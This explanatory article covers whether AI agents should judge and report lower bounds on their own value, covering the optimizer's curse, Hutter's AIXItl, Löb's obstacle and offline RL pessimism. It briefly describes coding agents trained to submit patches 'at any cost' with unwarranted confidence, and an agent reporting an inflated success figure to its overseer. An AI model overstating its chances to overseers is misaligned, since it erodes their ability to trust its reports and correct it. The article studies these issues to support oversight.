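# Should AI agents report lower bounds on the value of their own actions?

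## What does it mean for an agent to report a lower bound on its own value?

Pessimistic self-assessment is the proposal that an AI agent should judge each planned action by a lower bound, a figure the action's true value is unlikely to fall below, instead of by its best guess. The agent may use this bound to choose what to do or report it to the people who oversee it. The proposal responds to a statistical problem, which is that an agent that picks the action with the highest estimated value tends to pick one it has overestimated, even when its estimates are not too high on average. The terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards how to act over many steps.

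### A coding agent and what its attempt is worth

Suppose a coding agent, a language model that can run commands on a computer, is offered the task of fixing a calendar program that crashes on 29 February. Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) trained an agent of this kind in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, and their definitions fit this example. An action is one command, such as a file search, an edit or a test run. After each action, the agent receives the command's output. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its next action based on what it has seen so far, starting with the bug report. Here the policy is the language model itself, which gives a probability to every command it could write next. The reward is a number that scores what the agent did. It stays at 0 until the agent submits a patch (its proposed change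 to the code), and then it is 1 if the patch passes a set of tests and 0 if it fails. During training, Golubev and colleagues also subtract a penalty for very long attempts, which this example leaves out.

The value of a policy at a given point is the total reward expected from following it from then on. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives the general definition, which lets a designer count later rewards for less than earlier ones. If the only reward comes at the end and is not discounted, value is the chance that the finished patch passes. If the agent would succeed in 40 of 100 fresh attempts at the calendar bug, its value at the start is 0.4. Once it has found the faulty line, its value might be 0.7.

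A Q-value is the value of taking one particular action now and following the policy afterwards. Suppose the agent has written a patch but not yet tested it. Submitting it immediately has a Q-value of 0.5 if such patches pass half the time, while running the tests first might have a Q-value of 0.7. An agent that knew these values exactly could choose the action with the highest Q-value and never do worse as a result.

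Agents can only estimate their own value, and the reward in this example gives them little reason to admit that they will probably fail, because a broken patch earns 0, the same as no patch. Golubev and colleagues observe that such a reward encourages the agent to submit "at any cost" and to act confidently even when a solution is unlikely. They suggest training the model to state a confidence score, so that it can decide when to stop.

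### Why unbiased estimates disappoint

An agent that frankly reports its best estimate can still overstate the value of its action. Suppose it has ten possible repairs, none of which would improve on leaving the program alone, so each is worth 0. The agent doesn't know this and estimates each repair separately. Its estimates are unbiased, meaning that the errors average out to zero, and each has a standard error of 1, which is the typical size of an error. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the estimate for any repair named in advance will average 0, but the highest of the ten estimates will average about 1.54. An agent that chooses the repair with the highest estimate will therefore overestimate its value by about 1.54 on average.

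Smith and Winkler named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), a paper about business decisions rather than machines. In their figures, the average disappointment is 0.56 standard errors for two equal options, 0.85 for three and 1.54 for ten. Ben-Haim reprints these figures in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019).

The proof compares the option with the highest estimate (the pick) with the option that is truly best. The pick's estimate is at least as high as the best option's, and its true value is no higher, so its overestimate is at least as large. Which option is truly best does not depend on the noise, so the best option's overestimate averages zero, and the pick's must average zero or more.

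Ten equal options are a hard case, because only noise separates their estimates. When the options differ in value, the chooser picks the best one more often and the disappointment shrinks, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first thought. For three options spaced one standard error apart, they originally gave a disappointment of 0.22. Their *Correction to* the paper (2007) traces that number to a simulation error and replaces it with 0.54. The chooser finds the best option 73% of the time in this case. Disappointment also shrinks when the estimates share errors. If the coding agent has misjudged how tangled the whole program is, all ten estimates move together and their ranking is less distorted.

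In reinforcement learning the choice repeats at every step. Q-learning, a standard method, updates each Q-value towards the reward received plus the highest estimate at the next step, so an overestimate can spread to earlier steps. In Murphy's example, one action ends the task with a reward of 0, and the other leads to a place with many further actions, whose rewards average −0.1 with a standard deviation of 1. The second action is worse, but some of the many noisy estimates that follow it will be well above zero by luck, so the algorithm may learn to choose it.

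Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand. If the true values of past repairs vary about as much as the estimates vary through error, and both follow bell curves, the right correction is to move each estimate halfway back to the past average. Unbiased estimates of a given true value average out to that value. With corrected estimates, the true values of repairs that share an estimate average out to that estimate, and this still holds after the agent picks the repair that looks best. Ben-Haim questions where the prior probabilities would come from. An agent may have thousands of precedents for a routine bug but almost none for an unfamiliar system.

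### Valid bounds and tight bounds

A lower bound is a figure that the true value does not fall below, either certainly or with a stated probability. A bound is valid if it is at or below the true value, and tight if it is close to it. If the calendar repair's true chance of success is 0.4, a bound of 0.5 is invalid, while 0.38 and 0.05 are both valid. An overseer learns little from 0.05 because it is so far below the true value.

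An agent that always reports 0 as the lower bound on its chance of success will never give an invalid bound, since a chance cannot be negative, but its reports will be uninformative. *Policy Certificates* (Dann, Li and colleagues, 2018) proposes that a learning agent state, before each attempt, an interval for its own expected reward and a limit on how far it falls short of the best possible policy. The paper notes that the widest conceivable interval would be trivially valid, so its definition also limits either the running total of the certified shortfalls or the number of attempts on which the certified shortfall may exceed a given size. Any scheme that trains or pays an agent for valid bounds has to reward tightness as well.

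If an agent uses lower bounds to choose among actions, the probability it states has to be the probability that all the bounds are valid together. Suppose it has a bound for each of ten repairs, and each bound is valid with probability 95%. If the errors are independent, all ten are valid together only about 60% of the time, and an agent that picks the highest bound is more likely to pick an invalid one than if it picked at random.

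A lower bound also differs from a calibrated probability. An agent's probabilities are calibrated if they match actual frequencies, so about 60 in 100 of the tasks to which it gives 0.6 should succeed. If half of those tasks are easy, with a true chance of success of 0.9, and half are hard, with a true chance of 0.3, then 0.6 is perfectly calibrated over the group but too high to be a lower bound for any of the hard tasks. Reporting 0.3 for every task would be valid but badly calibrated, since twice as many tasks would succeed as reported. A report of "at least 0.3, with 95% confidence" contains two probabilities, because 0.3 is a bound on the chance that the patch succeeds and 95% is the agent's confidence that the bound holds.

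People also confuse this sort of pessimism with risk aversion, which is a preference about outcomes. If the reward is instead hours of work saved, one repair might save 4 hours for certain, while another saves 10 hours or none with equal chance, for an average of 5. An agent that knows these odds exactly can report lower bounds equal to the averages, 4 and 5, and it takes the gamble if it chooses the higher bound. A risk-averse agent with the same knowledge might take the sure 4 hours. The caution in a lower bound comes from not knowing the average, so it disappears as the agent learns. Dann and colleagues make this distinction for their certificates, which cover only expected reward. They leave measures of variability, which matter where a single bad result is intolerable, to later work.

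### Choosing by a bound and reporting one

An agent can use lower bounds on value in two ways. In pessimistic choice, it picks the action with the highest lower bound instead of the one with the highest estimate. In pessimistic report, it tells an overseer a lower bound on the value of its own action.

Suppose the agent sees two ways to repair the calendar. It estimates that a small fix has a 0.82 chance of passing, with a lower bound of 0.78 because it has made many such fixes. It estimates that rewriting the date code has a 0.90 chance, with a lower bound of only 0.35 because it has rarely tried a rewrite like this. The agent would choose the rewrite if it compared the estimates, but the small fix if it compared the lower bounds.

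*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) explains why choosing by lower bounds can be better. It proves a limit on how much a chooser can lose by ranking options on an imperfect score. The first part of the limit stays small even if most options are underestimated, as long as at least one good option's score is not much too low. The second part is the largest overestimate among all the options, so one large overestimate can spoil the choice. If every score is a valid lower bound, no option is overestimated, and the chooser loses at most the gap between the best option's true value and its bound.

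An agent can report a lower bound without choosing by it, and vice versa. It could choose the rewrite by its estimate and still report 0.35, or choose the small fix by its bound and then report 0.95 to its overseer. Choosing by the bound changes what the agent does even if nobody is watching, whereas reporting the bound changes nothing until someone acts on the report.

An overseer can use a lower bound to decide whether to approve an action. Suppose a working patch is worth 1 and a broken one is worth -3 because it has to be undone. The patch is then worth accepting when its chance of passing exceeds 0.75, so a lower bound of 0.78 on that chance justifies approval. A bound of 0.35 does not, but it doesn't prove that the patch is bad, because a hopeless task and an unfamiliar one can yield the same low bound. The overseer can then ask for a review or an upper bound. If the upper bound is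 also below 0.75, declining is safe. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) recommends this kind of rule for policy certificates, with deployment only when the certified shortfall is within tolerance and more data collection otherwise.

An overseer who approves only proposals that appear to help brings back the optimizer's curse, even when there is a single proposal and the agent does no choosing. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) works through an example for systems that propose changes, measure them and keep those that seem to help. Suppose a change has a true value of -1 and is measured with a standard error of 1. About one in six such changes will measure as a gain and pass. Those that pass are overestimated by 1.53 on average, so the overseer sees an average gain of about 0.53 when the change actually causes a loss of 1. Unbiased reports are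 therefore unsafe to approve at face value, which is a reason to want pessimistic reports however the agent chooses.

Even an exact report of the agent's own value would not settle the overseer's decision, which also depends on the value of the alternatives, and the overseer has to learn that from another source. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, describe two moments at which an agent has the same 82% risk of failure. A more capable helper could rescue the first attempt, but nobody could rescue the second, so the overseer should hand over the first and abandon the second. In their tests on ALFWorld, a simulated household in which agents carry out chores, handing over was the best response at 46% of the moments with a predicted failure risk above 70%, and quitting was best at 48%.

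An agent could get a lower bound on its value from a formal proof. It could also estimate its value from records of past attempts and subtract a margin that is larger when there are fewer records. A third method is to keep several world-models, which are hypotheses that predict what the agent will observe and what reward it will get after each action, and to take the lowest value that any of them implies. Finally, developers can train a language model to state a cautious figure itself. This would build on the plain self-estimates that *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) collects by asking agents for their own probability of success.

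## Can an agent prove that it does not overrate itself?

In principle it can. Marcus Hutter designed AIXItl, an agent that runs a huge number of programs and takes the action of whichever program rates itself highest. The agent considers a program only if a formal proof shows that the program never rates itself above its value. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* gives an early outline of the design, and *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) gives the details. AIXItl is far too slow to use, but it is an unusually pure case of pessimistic choice, because its lower bounds hold with certainty, not just with a stated probability.

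### AIXI and the universal mixture

AIXItl is a computable substitute for AIXI, an idealized agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI does not know what world it is in, so it starts with every world-model that a computer program can express. It gives each program a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, so a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1024. This weighted collection is called the universal mixture. As observations arrive, AIXI drops the world-models that predicted something else, then chooses the action with the highest weighted average of total reward over the rest. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that no other agent has a higher expected reward under the mixture, although some agents will do better in particular worlds.

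Nobody can compute a policy's value under the mixture exactly, because the sum has infinitely many terms and there is no general way to determine which programs will ever produce an output. If rewards are never negative, one can approach the value from below by running more and more of the programs for longer and adding up the weighted rewards found so far. Each addition can only raise the total, so every running total is a lower bound, but how far it is below the true value is unknown.

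Hutter first considers an agent that plans by brute force with a mixture of short, fast world-models. He finds it of little practical interest because it is only guaranteed to match other brute-force planners, and a brute-force chess program with a reasonable time limit plays very badly. He therefore lets programs propose actions by any method and looks for a way to choose among them.

### Programs that rate themselves

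In every cycle, each competing program reads the history so far and prints a number w and an action y. The number is the program's claim about its own value if the agent takes this program's actions from now on. The predicate VA(p), short for "valid approximation", is true if the claims of program p never exceed its value under the universal mixture. This must hold in every cycle and after every possible history, however unlikely, including histories in which other programs chose the earlier actions. If rewards are never negative, a program that has no higher valid claim can print 0, which is always valid.

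Some programs of this kind are easy to write. One can take any simple rule for choosing actions and add a routine that computes the rule's running total over a million steps and prints the result as the claim. The proof of VA needs little more than the fact that part of a sum of non-negative terms cannot exceed the whole. Hutter argues that, with enough computing time, provable claims can come as close as one likes to the highest value that any policy has under the mixture. A proof can also be quicker than a calculation, since it may show that a slow world-model gives a high reward without running the model to the end.

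AIXItl has three limits: l_P on the length of a proof, l on the length of a program, and t on the program's computing time in each cycle.

1. Write out every string of l_P bits and check whether it encodes a proof of VA(p) for some program p. Keep the programs that have such a proof.
2. Discard every program longer than l bits.
3. Put a timer on the rest. If a program has not finished within t steps in some cycle, stop it and enter a claim of 0 and an arbitrary action in its place.
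4. In each cycle, run all the remaining programs on the history so far.
5. Carry out the action of the program with the highest claim.
6. Record the new observation and reward, and return to step 4.

A program that always prints 0 passes the proof test, but under Hutter's rule it never controls the agent while another program has a positive claim. A program worth 0.7 that prints 0.3 loses to a program worth 0.5 that prints 0.5. Since the proofs exclude claims that are too high, programs compete for control by having a high value and a provable claim close to it. The claim only has to exceed those of rival programs, so a program worth 0.8 can beat one that prints 0.6 by printing 0.61. But the search also covers variants of that program with higher claims, as long as they and their proofs fit within the limits.

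Proofs also remove the optimizer's curse, however many programs compete. If none of a billion claims exceeds the value of its program, the highest claim doesn't either.

### What the proof search guarantees and costs

Hutter's Theorem 14 compares AIXItl with every program that respects the limits l and t and has a proof of VA no longer than l_P. It states that AIXItl is "effectively more or equally intelligent" than any of them, which has a narrow technical meaning: in every cycle and after every history, AIXItl's claim is at least as high as the other program's. (AIXItl's own claim is the highest one among its candidates.)

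The description of AIXItl is very short, since its length grows only with the logarithm of the three limits, but running it takes very long. The setup takes time of order l_P² × 2^(l_P), because there are 2^(l_P) strings to examine and checking each one takes time of order l_P². After that, each cycle takes time of order 2^l × t. With l at only 100 bits, or about twelve typed characters, each cycle could involve up to about 10^30 programs. The proofs have to be longer than the programs they are about, and with l_P at 1,000 bits the setup would involve about 10^301 strings.

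Hutter calls the factor 2^l unreasonably large and expects a direct implementation to work in toy environments at best. He suggests that theorem provers or other clever searches could replace the blind enumeration, but thinks removing the factor without losing generality will almost certainly be very difficult.

### When the agent breaks a valid claim

Theorem 14 is about claims, and a higher claim does not guarantee a higher reward. As an illustration, with numbers that do not come from Hutter, suppose a task lasts two cycles and gives its whole reward at the end. Program p would earn 0.8 if the agent followed it throughout, while program p′ would earn 0.6, even if it took over halfway.

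| Program | Claim in cycle 1 | Claim in cycle 2 | Reward if the agent follows it to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| p′ | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

In cycle 1, AIXItl takes p's action because p has the higher claim. In cycle 2, p is still worth 0.8, but its claim is only 0.5, perhaps because its new situation is harder to analyse in the time allowed. AIXItl switches to p′ and earns 0.6. Every claim in the table is valid, yet the agent has earned less than the 0.8 that it based its first choice on. An overseer who required a success chance of at least 0.75 would have approved the task because of the 0.8 claim, which was correct for p, although the agent's own chance of success was only 0.6.

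Switching between policies does no harm when the figures are exact. *On-line Policy Iteration with Policy Switching for Markov Decision Processes* (2021) studies an agent that follows, at each point, whichever policy has the highest true value there. Such an agent does at least as well as the best single policy in the set. *Oracle-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Max Value Ensembles* (2024) shows that an agent can do much worse if it follows the highest approximate value instead. In the table, every error is an underestimate, but the errors still do damage because p's error grows from one cycle to the next.

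Hutter points out that a program that takes over has to continue a strategy another program began, which is hard in the middle of a chess game and easy between games. But the loss in the table occurs even though p′ takes over smoothly.

A stricter condition on the claims fixes the fault. After every history, a program's claim must be at most the expected next reward plus the program's own expected next claim, with both expectations taken under the mixture. If all claims after a fixed last cycle are also set to 0, the agent's value is always at least the highest current claim, however often the agent switches programs.

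The proof works backwards from the end. After the last cycle, there is nothing left to earn and every claim is 0, so the statement is true. Now assume that it is true from cycle k+1 onwards, and let p be the program with the highest claim in cycle k. The agent carries out p's action, receives a reward and enters cycle k+1. By assumption, its value there is at least the highest claim in that cycle, and therefore at least p's new claim, even if another program takes control. So the agent's value in cycle k is at least the expected next reward plus p's expected next claim. By the new condition, that sum is at least p's claim in cycle k. The statement is therefore true in cycle k, and repeating this step proves it for every earlier cycle.

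In the illustration, the condition rules out p's opening claim of 0.8, because the next reward is 0 and the next claim is 0.5. A version of p that claims 0.5 in both cycles loses to p′ from the start, and the agent earns the 0.6 that p′ claims. If another version can prove 0.8 in both cycles, it keeps control and earns 0.8. The drawback is that a program can no longer make a high early claim that it cannot support later.

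The timer in step 3 can invalidate claims in the same way. The proof of VA covers the original program, but if that program later exceeds t steps, the agent gets an arbitrary action instead of the one the earlier claim relied on. Applying the stricter condition to programs with the timer built in solves this problem too.

### Good programs without proofs

AIXItl does not select a program that acts well but cannot support a high claim about its own value. Hutter doubts that, beyond a certain complexity, a program could act well without anything resembling a justification. But he accepts that the program might not be able to turn this justification into an estimate of value within a reasonable time. The agent that repairs the calendar program would probably be rejected for this reason. It may fix bugs well, but a short proof about the value of a large neural network under the universal mixture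 is hard to imagine.

Some programs satisfy VA although no proof of it exists. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) constructs a case in which this is true of every program that satisfies VA. The weights in the mixture depend on a reference machine, the computer on which the programs run. Leike's machine begins each cycle by searching for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and it searches longer in later cycles. If it ever found one, it would print a claim of 2 for the program it was running, although no value can exceed 1. Otherwise it runs the program normally.

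If arithmetic is consistent, the search never succeeds and the machine gives the same outputs as an ordinary one. But a proof of VA(p) for any program p would also prove that the search never succeeds, and therefore that arithmetic is consistent. Kurt Gödel showed that arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. So no program passes the test, not even one that always prints 0, and raising the limits does not help. Stronger axioms would solve the problem for this machine, but Leike notes that the same construction works against any formal system that cannot prove its own consistency. The machine is contrived, and the simple programs described earlier can still pass on an ordinary one.

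### A bound on an average over worlds

Even a proved claim only bounds the weighted average of the program's value over the worlds in the mixture, and its value in the actual world may be lower. Leike describes a mixture that gives a weight of 0.999 to a world in which one first action leads to full reward for ever and another leads to none. If full reward is 1, a program that starts with the rewarded action can validly claim 0.999. It earns nothing if the two actions have the opposite results in the actual world.

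A claim guarantees more about the program's value in the actual world when that world has a larger share of the total weight. Suppose the share is 0.9 and a program claims 0.95. The other worlds can contribute at most 0.1 to the average, so the actual world must contribute at least 0.85, and the program's value there is at least 0.85/0.9, or about 0.94. If the share is 0.01, the other worlds could account for the entire claim, so it guarantees nothing about the actual world. The agent doesn't know the actual world's share, although that share tends to grow as observations eliminate other world-models. A bound that held in every world-model would have to use the worst case instead of an average.

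A bad mixture can also make claims much too low. Leike proves that for any computable policy there are weights under which AIXI follows that policy as long as the policy's expected reward stays above some small amount. These weights fall almost entirely on worlds in which any departure from the policy ends all reward. Under such a mixture, a program that departs from the policy cannot validly claim more than a tiny value, even if it would do very well in the actual world. AIXI never tries departing, so it never learns how well that would work. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) cites this as a reason AIXI may not learn to act optimally in the world it is in.

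The numbers are also poorly suited to a pessimistic report. After observations eliminate some world-models, the weights of the rest add up to less than 1. Hutter does not rescale them, because rescaling would multiply every program's value by the same factor and leave the ranking unchanged. But if the remaining weights add up to 0.01, a program with an expected reward of 50 cannot claim more than 0.5. The claims remain valid and still rank the programs, but an overseer who reads them as expected rewards will underestimate those rewards more and more as the history grows.

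### Can a proof system vouch for itself?

The guarantee behind a claim also depends on the axioms, since a system with false axioms can prove false things. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, limits a system's ability to guard against this by proving its own reliability. By the theorem, if a system can prove "if this system proves S, then S is true" for some statement S, then it can prove S itself. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) concludes that a system can prove its own reliability about a statement only when it can already prove that statement. If it could do so for every statement, it could prove every statement, including false ones. The limit that Leike uses, that consistent arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, is the special case in which S is a contradiction.

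This becomes an obstacle when one agent has to approve another. Suppose agent A will hand over control to agent B only if A can prove that B's actions will be safe, and B takes only actions that it can prove safe from the same axioms. A cannot check B's future proofs one by one, because B has not yet met the situations they will be about. A must instead prove that whatever B proves is true. Since B's axioms are also A's, A would be proving that its own proofs can be trusted, which Löb's theorem rules out. LessWrong's *tiling agents* calls this problem the Löbian obstacle.

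*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) applies it to an agent that wants to rewrite itself, and observes that the agent cannot affirm that even its present reasoning is sound. According to the paper, the problem is easier if the second agent may think but not act. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent for the same reason when agents reason about themselves, and proposes two logics that avoid this.

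AIXItl does not run into the obstacle in normal operation, because it checks proofs mechanically and runs the programs that pass, without having to prove that proofs are reliable. The people who build it have to trust the proofs themselves, by believing the axioms.

The obstacle does affect a variant that Hutter suggests. In each cycle, a program could look for a proof that its current claim is not too high, and print 0 if it finds none. Hutter considers VA easy to prove for such a program, because one only has to recognize that it checks itself. But to prove VA this way, one must get from "the program has found a proof that its claim is valid" to "its claim is valid" for an unlimited range of histories. Löb's theorem blocks this general step if the program's checks and the proof of VA use the same axioms. The program could instead check its claims in a weaker system that the outer system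 can prove reliable. Hutter also mentions the option of calculating the claim as a running total, so that its validity follows from the arithmetic.

AIXItl cannot be one of its own candidates because it needs about 2^l × t steps per cycle, and each candidate is limited to t. A larger AIXItl could include a smaller one among its candidates. The smaller agent accepts only a finite list of programs, so the larger one's proofs could establish VA separately for each program on the list, without assuming that proofs are reliable in general. The switching problem would be more serious. The smaller agent's highest claim may be too high for the smaller agent itself, and then no sound proof can certify it. The stricter condition on claims would remove this difficulty.

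Agents can also avoid the obstacle by giving up certainty. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and they sketch conditions under which such agents would preserve their properties over time. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers it plausible that a system could trust itself if it produced revisable estimates instead of proofs.

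### Does AIXItl approach AIXI?

Hutter expected AIXItl to behave more and more like AIXI as the three limits grow, but in 2003 he gave no proof and said only that it should converge "in some sense". Leike's machine is a counterexample, because the list of accepted programs stays empty however large the limits are.

Leike favours a simpler approximation, based on an earlier result. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that no program that keeps revising its answer can be sure of eventually settling on AIXI's action. One reason is that two actions may have the same value, and a finite calculation may never reveal the tie. But there is a program that eventually settles on an action whose value is within a small margin of the best. Stopping it after a fixed time gives a computable agent, and Leike states that this agent, unlike AIXItl, converges to AIXI as the time grows.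 However, a program that may revise its estimates both up and down does not, in general, provide a lower bound when it stops, whereas AIXItl's claims are lower bounds at every setting of its limits.

*Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018) drops AIXItl's cap on program length and replaces its fixed time limit with models of computation in which every program is guaranteed to finish.

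*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) reports that one can prove AIXItl converges when the value can be approached from below, depending on the strength of the proof system. It cites a theorem from the textbook *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024). This result is compatible with Leike's counterexample, which uses a machine that the proof system cannot prove the necessary facts about.

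The first condition excludes many ordinary reward schemes. Wyeth and Hutter show that approximation from below can fail when rewards may be negative, as when an overseer scores a broken patch at −3. A running total is then no longer a lower bound, because world-models that haven't been run yet may add penalties. Adding a constant to every reward would remove the negative numbers, but it can also change which policy is best, because some world-models predict that the interaction may end early and the constant makes each additional cycle before the end worth more.

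## How does a lower confidence bound change what an agent does?

A lower confidence bound makes an agent favor actions that did fairly well in many trials over actions that did very well in a few. The bound is an estimate of an action's value from data, minus a margin that grows as the data get scarcer. Unlike AIXItl's proved claims, it is valid only with a stated probability, but an agent can compute it from a record of past attempts. Most of the theory comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a policy from a fixed record of actions and rewards without running new trials.

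### A choice between two actions

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. The record contains 400 trials of action A, with an average reward of 0.70, and 4 trials of action B, with an average of 0.90. An agent that chooses by average reward picks B.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how far an average is likely to lie above the true value. For n independent rewards between 0 and 1, the chance of an excess greater than t is at most e^(−2nt²). If the agent accepts a chance δ of being wrong, solving for t gives the margin:

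margin = √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

If the agent allows each bound a 2.5% chance of failure (δ = 0.025), the bounds are both valid with at least 95% probability.

| Action | Trials | Average | Margin | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.63 |
| B | 4 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.22 |

A pessimistic agent therefore picks A. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so A, with 100 times the data, has a tenth of B's margin. If B's average stayed at 0.90, its bound would overtake A's after 26 trials.

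If B is really worth 0.90, the cautious agent gives up about 0.20 every time it picks A.

### Why the bounds must hold together

As with the ten repairs, a separate 95% bound for each action is not enough when an agent picks the action with the highest bound. With 100 actions and independent errors, the chance that at least one bound is invalid is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99.4%. If all 100 actions are equally good, the highest bound is invalid whenever any bound is.

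The remedy is to divide the permitted 5% among all the actions, so that with 100 actions each bound has a 0.05% chance of failing. This works even if the errors are related, because the chance that at least one bound fails is never more than the sum of their individual chances. The margins widen slowly as actions are added, since δ affects them only through the square root of a logarithm. They are about 1.6 times as wide as a single 95% margin with 100 actions, and about 2.4 times as wide with a million. The count has to include every action the agent could have picked, not just those that looked promising after the data were collected.

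### How much a pessimistic choice can lose

Let a* be the action with the highest true value and â the one with the highest lower bound. For each action, let r be its true value, m its average in the record and b its margin. We can bound the loss from choosing â instead of a* in four steps.

1. If the best action's average is not too low by more than its margin, then r(a*) ≤ m(a*) + b(a*).
2. The right-hand side equals the best action's lower bound plus twice its margin, [m(a*) − b(a*)] + 2b(a*).
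3. The agent picked the highest lower bound, so m(a*) − b(a*) ≤ m(â) − b(â).
4. The chosen action's bound is valid, so m(â) − b(â) ≤ r(â).

Together these give r(a*) − r(â) ≤ 2b(a*), so the loss is at most twice the margin on the best action. Step 1 adds one more way for the guarantee to fail, so with the margins in the table it holds with probability at least 92.5%. Slightly wider margins would restore 95%.

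The result does not depend on the other actions' margins. If A is the best action, the agent loses at most 0.14, no matter how poor the data on B are. Adding a thousand barely tested actions would widen A's margin only from 0.07 to 0.11. If B is the best action, the agent is guaranteed to lose at most 1.36, but that guarantee is worthless because no loss can exceed 1.

The first three steps also show that the chosen action's lower bound is at most 2b(a*) below the best action's true value. An agent can therefore report to its overseer the same lower bound it used to choose the action, and this bound will be tight if the record contains many trials of the best action.

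Picking the action with the highest average reward carries no such guarantee. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two actions worth 1 and 0, whose rewards vary with a standard deviation of 1. The record contains the good action many times and the bad action once. An agent that picks the highest average loses at least 0.075 in expectation, however long the record is, because more trials of the good action don't make the bad action's single reward any less noisy. In a very long record the expected loss is about 0.16, which is the chance that this single reward exceeds 1. An agent that picks the highest lower bound, using joint 95% bounds, is misled only if that reward exceeds about 4, which happens in less than one in 50,000 records.

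### Adding the margin instead of subtracting it

Agents that can run new trials often add the margin to each average instead and pick the action with the highest upper bound, a rule known as optimism. A's upper bound is 0.77 and B's is above 1, so an optimistic agent tries B. The agent gains if B is good, and if B is bad, the new trials lower its average and shrink its margin until A has the higher upper bound. If B's average fell to 0.50, the agent would go back to A once B had about 26 trials.

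Optimistic mistakes thus tend to get corrected, but only because the agent sees the results and can choose again. An offline agent would choose B and never revise that choice. The two rules use the same margin, and *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) describes its penalty as the usual exploration bonus with the sign flipped. Steier draws the contrast in terms of data support, meaning how often the record contains the relevant actions and situations, which an exploring agent can create for itself but an offline agent inherits from earlier policies. A pessimistic agent that could explore may avoid B and never find out that it is good.

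### Pessimistic value iteration

Jin and colleagues extend pessimistic choice to tasks with many steps. Suppose a task has H steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, sets the value after the last step to 0 and works backwards. At step h it does the following for every situation x and action a:

1. Estimate from the record the expected next reward plus the pessimistic value of the situation that follows.
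2. Subtract a penalty Γ_h(x, a), which is large where data support is poor.
3. Raise the result to 0 if it is negative, and cap it at H − h + 1, the most reward that can still be left.
4. In each situation, pick the action with the highest resulting Q-value, and use that figure as the situation's pessimistic value.

Because the algorithm works backwards from later steps, a low bound on a later action can also lower the values of earlier moves. Suppose an early move leads to a situation in which B is the only action left. The algorithm values that situation at 0.22, so it gives the early move a Q-value of no more than 0.22 plus any immediate reward, even if that move appears in the record thousands of times.

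The penalty must, with a probability of at least 1 − ξ, be at least as large as the error in the estimate from the first step of the procedure, for all situations, actions and steps together. The designer chooses ξ, which is a small number. The error is the gap between the estimated and the true expectation of the next reward plus the next pessimistic value. Because this covers only one step ahead, the designer doesn't have to bound the error of a whole future at once.

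When the condition holds, each Q-value is at most the true expected next reward plus the expected next pessimistic value. This is the stricter condition that fixed AIXItl's switching fault, and the same backward argument shows that the pessimistic value at the start is a valid lower bound on the value of the policy the agent actually follows. Chen and colleagues prove the corresponding result for tasks without a fixed end, in which later rewards count for less.

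### Where the loss comes from

Jin and colleagues also split the loss of a learned policy, compared with the best one, into three terms that add up exactly:

- **Spurious correlation** is the sum of the overestimates along the path that the learned policy takes.
- **Intrinsic uncertainty** is the sum of the underestimates along the path that the best policy would take.
- **Optimization error** measures how far the agent fails to pick the actions with the highest estimates. It is zero or negative for an agent that always picks them.

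Spurious correlation is so called because the policy and the estimation errors come from the same recorded data. The learned policy tends to favour states and actions whose value is greatly overestimated, which is the optimizer's curse over a whole sequence of actions.

The two-action example shows how the terms combine. Suppose A is truly worth 0.70 and B only 0.50.

| The agent picks | Action | Spurious correlation | Intrinsic uncertainty | Optimization error | Loss |
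|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the highest average | B | 0.40 | 0 | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| the highest lower bound | A | −0.07 | 0.07 | 0 | 0 |

A penalty that meets the condition makes every error an underestimate, so spurious correlation can no longer add to the loss. The remaining loss comes from intrinsic uncertainty and is at most twice the expected sum of the penalties along the best policy's path. For a single-step task, this reduces to the earlier bound of twice the margin on the best action.

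An agent that uses a lower confidence bound can do better than the policy that produced its record. Mistakes can make up most of the record without doing harm, as long as it also contains the best path often enough. It also doesn't matter how the recorded actions were chosen, even if the earlier agent kept changing its policy as it learned. Jin and colleagues assume that the record comes from the environment in which the agent will act, so the guarantee no longer applies if a coding agent's record predates a change in the test suite.

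### What no method can remove

Some of the loss is unavoidable because the record lacks the information needed to prevent it. Suppose an agent has two actions and knows that one is worth 0.5. The record contains no trials of the other, which is worth 1 in one possible world and 0 in another. Because the record is the same in both worlds, any method chooses the same way in both. An agent that takes the familiar action loses 0.5 in the first world, and one that takes the untried action loses 0.5 in the second. Choosing by a fair coin toss reduces the worst expected loss to 0.25, which is the lowest any rule can achieve.

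Pessimism has no advantage over optimism in this example. It helps when a good action appears often in the record and some bad actions appear rarely, as in the choice between A and B.

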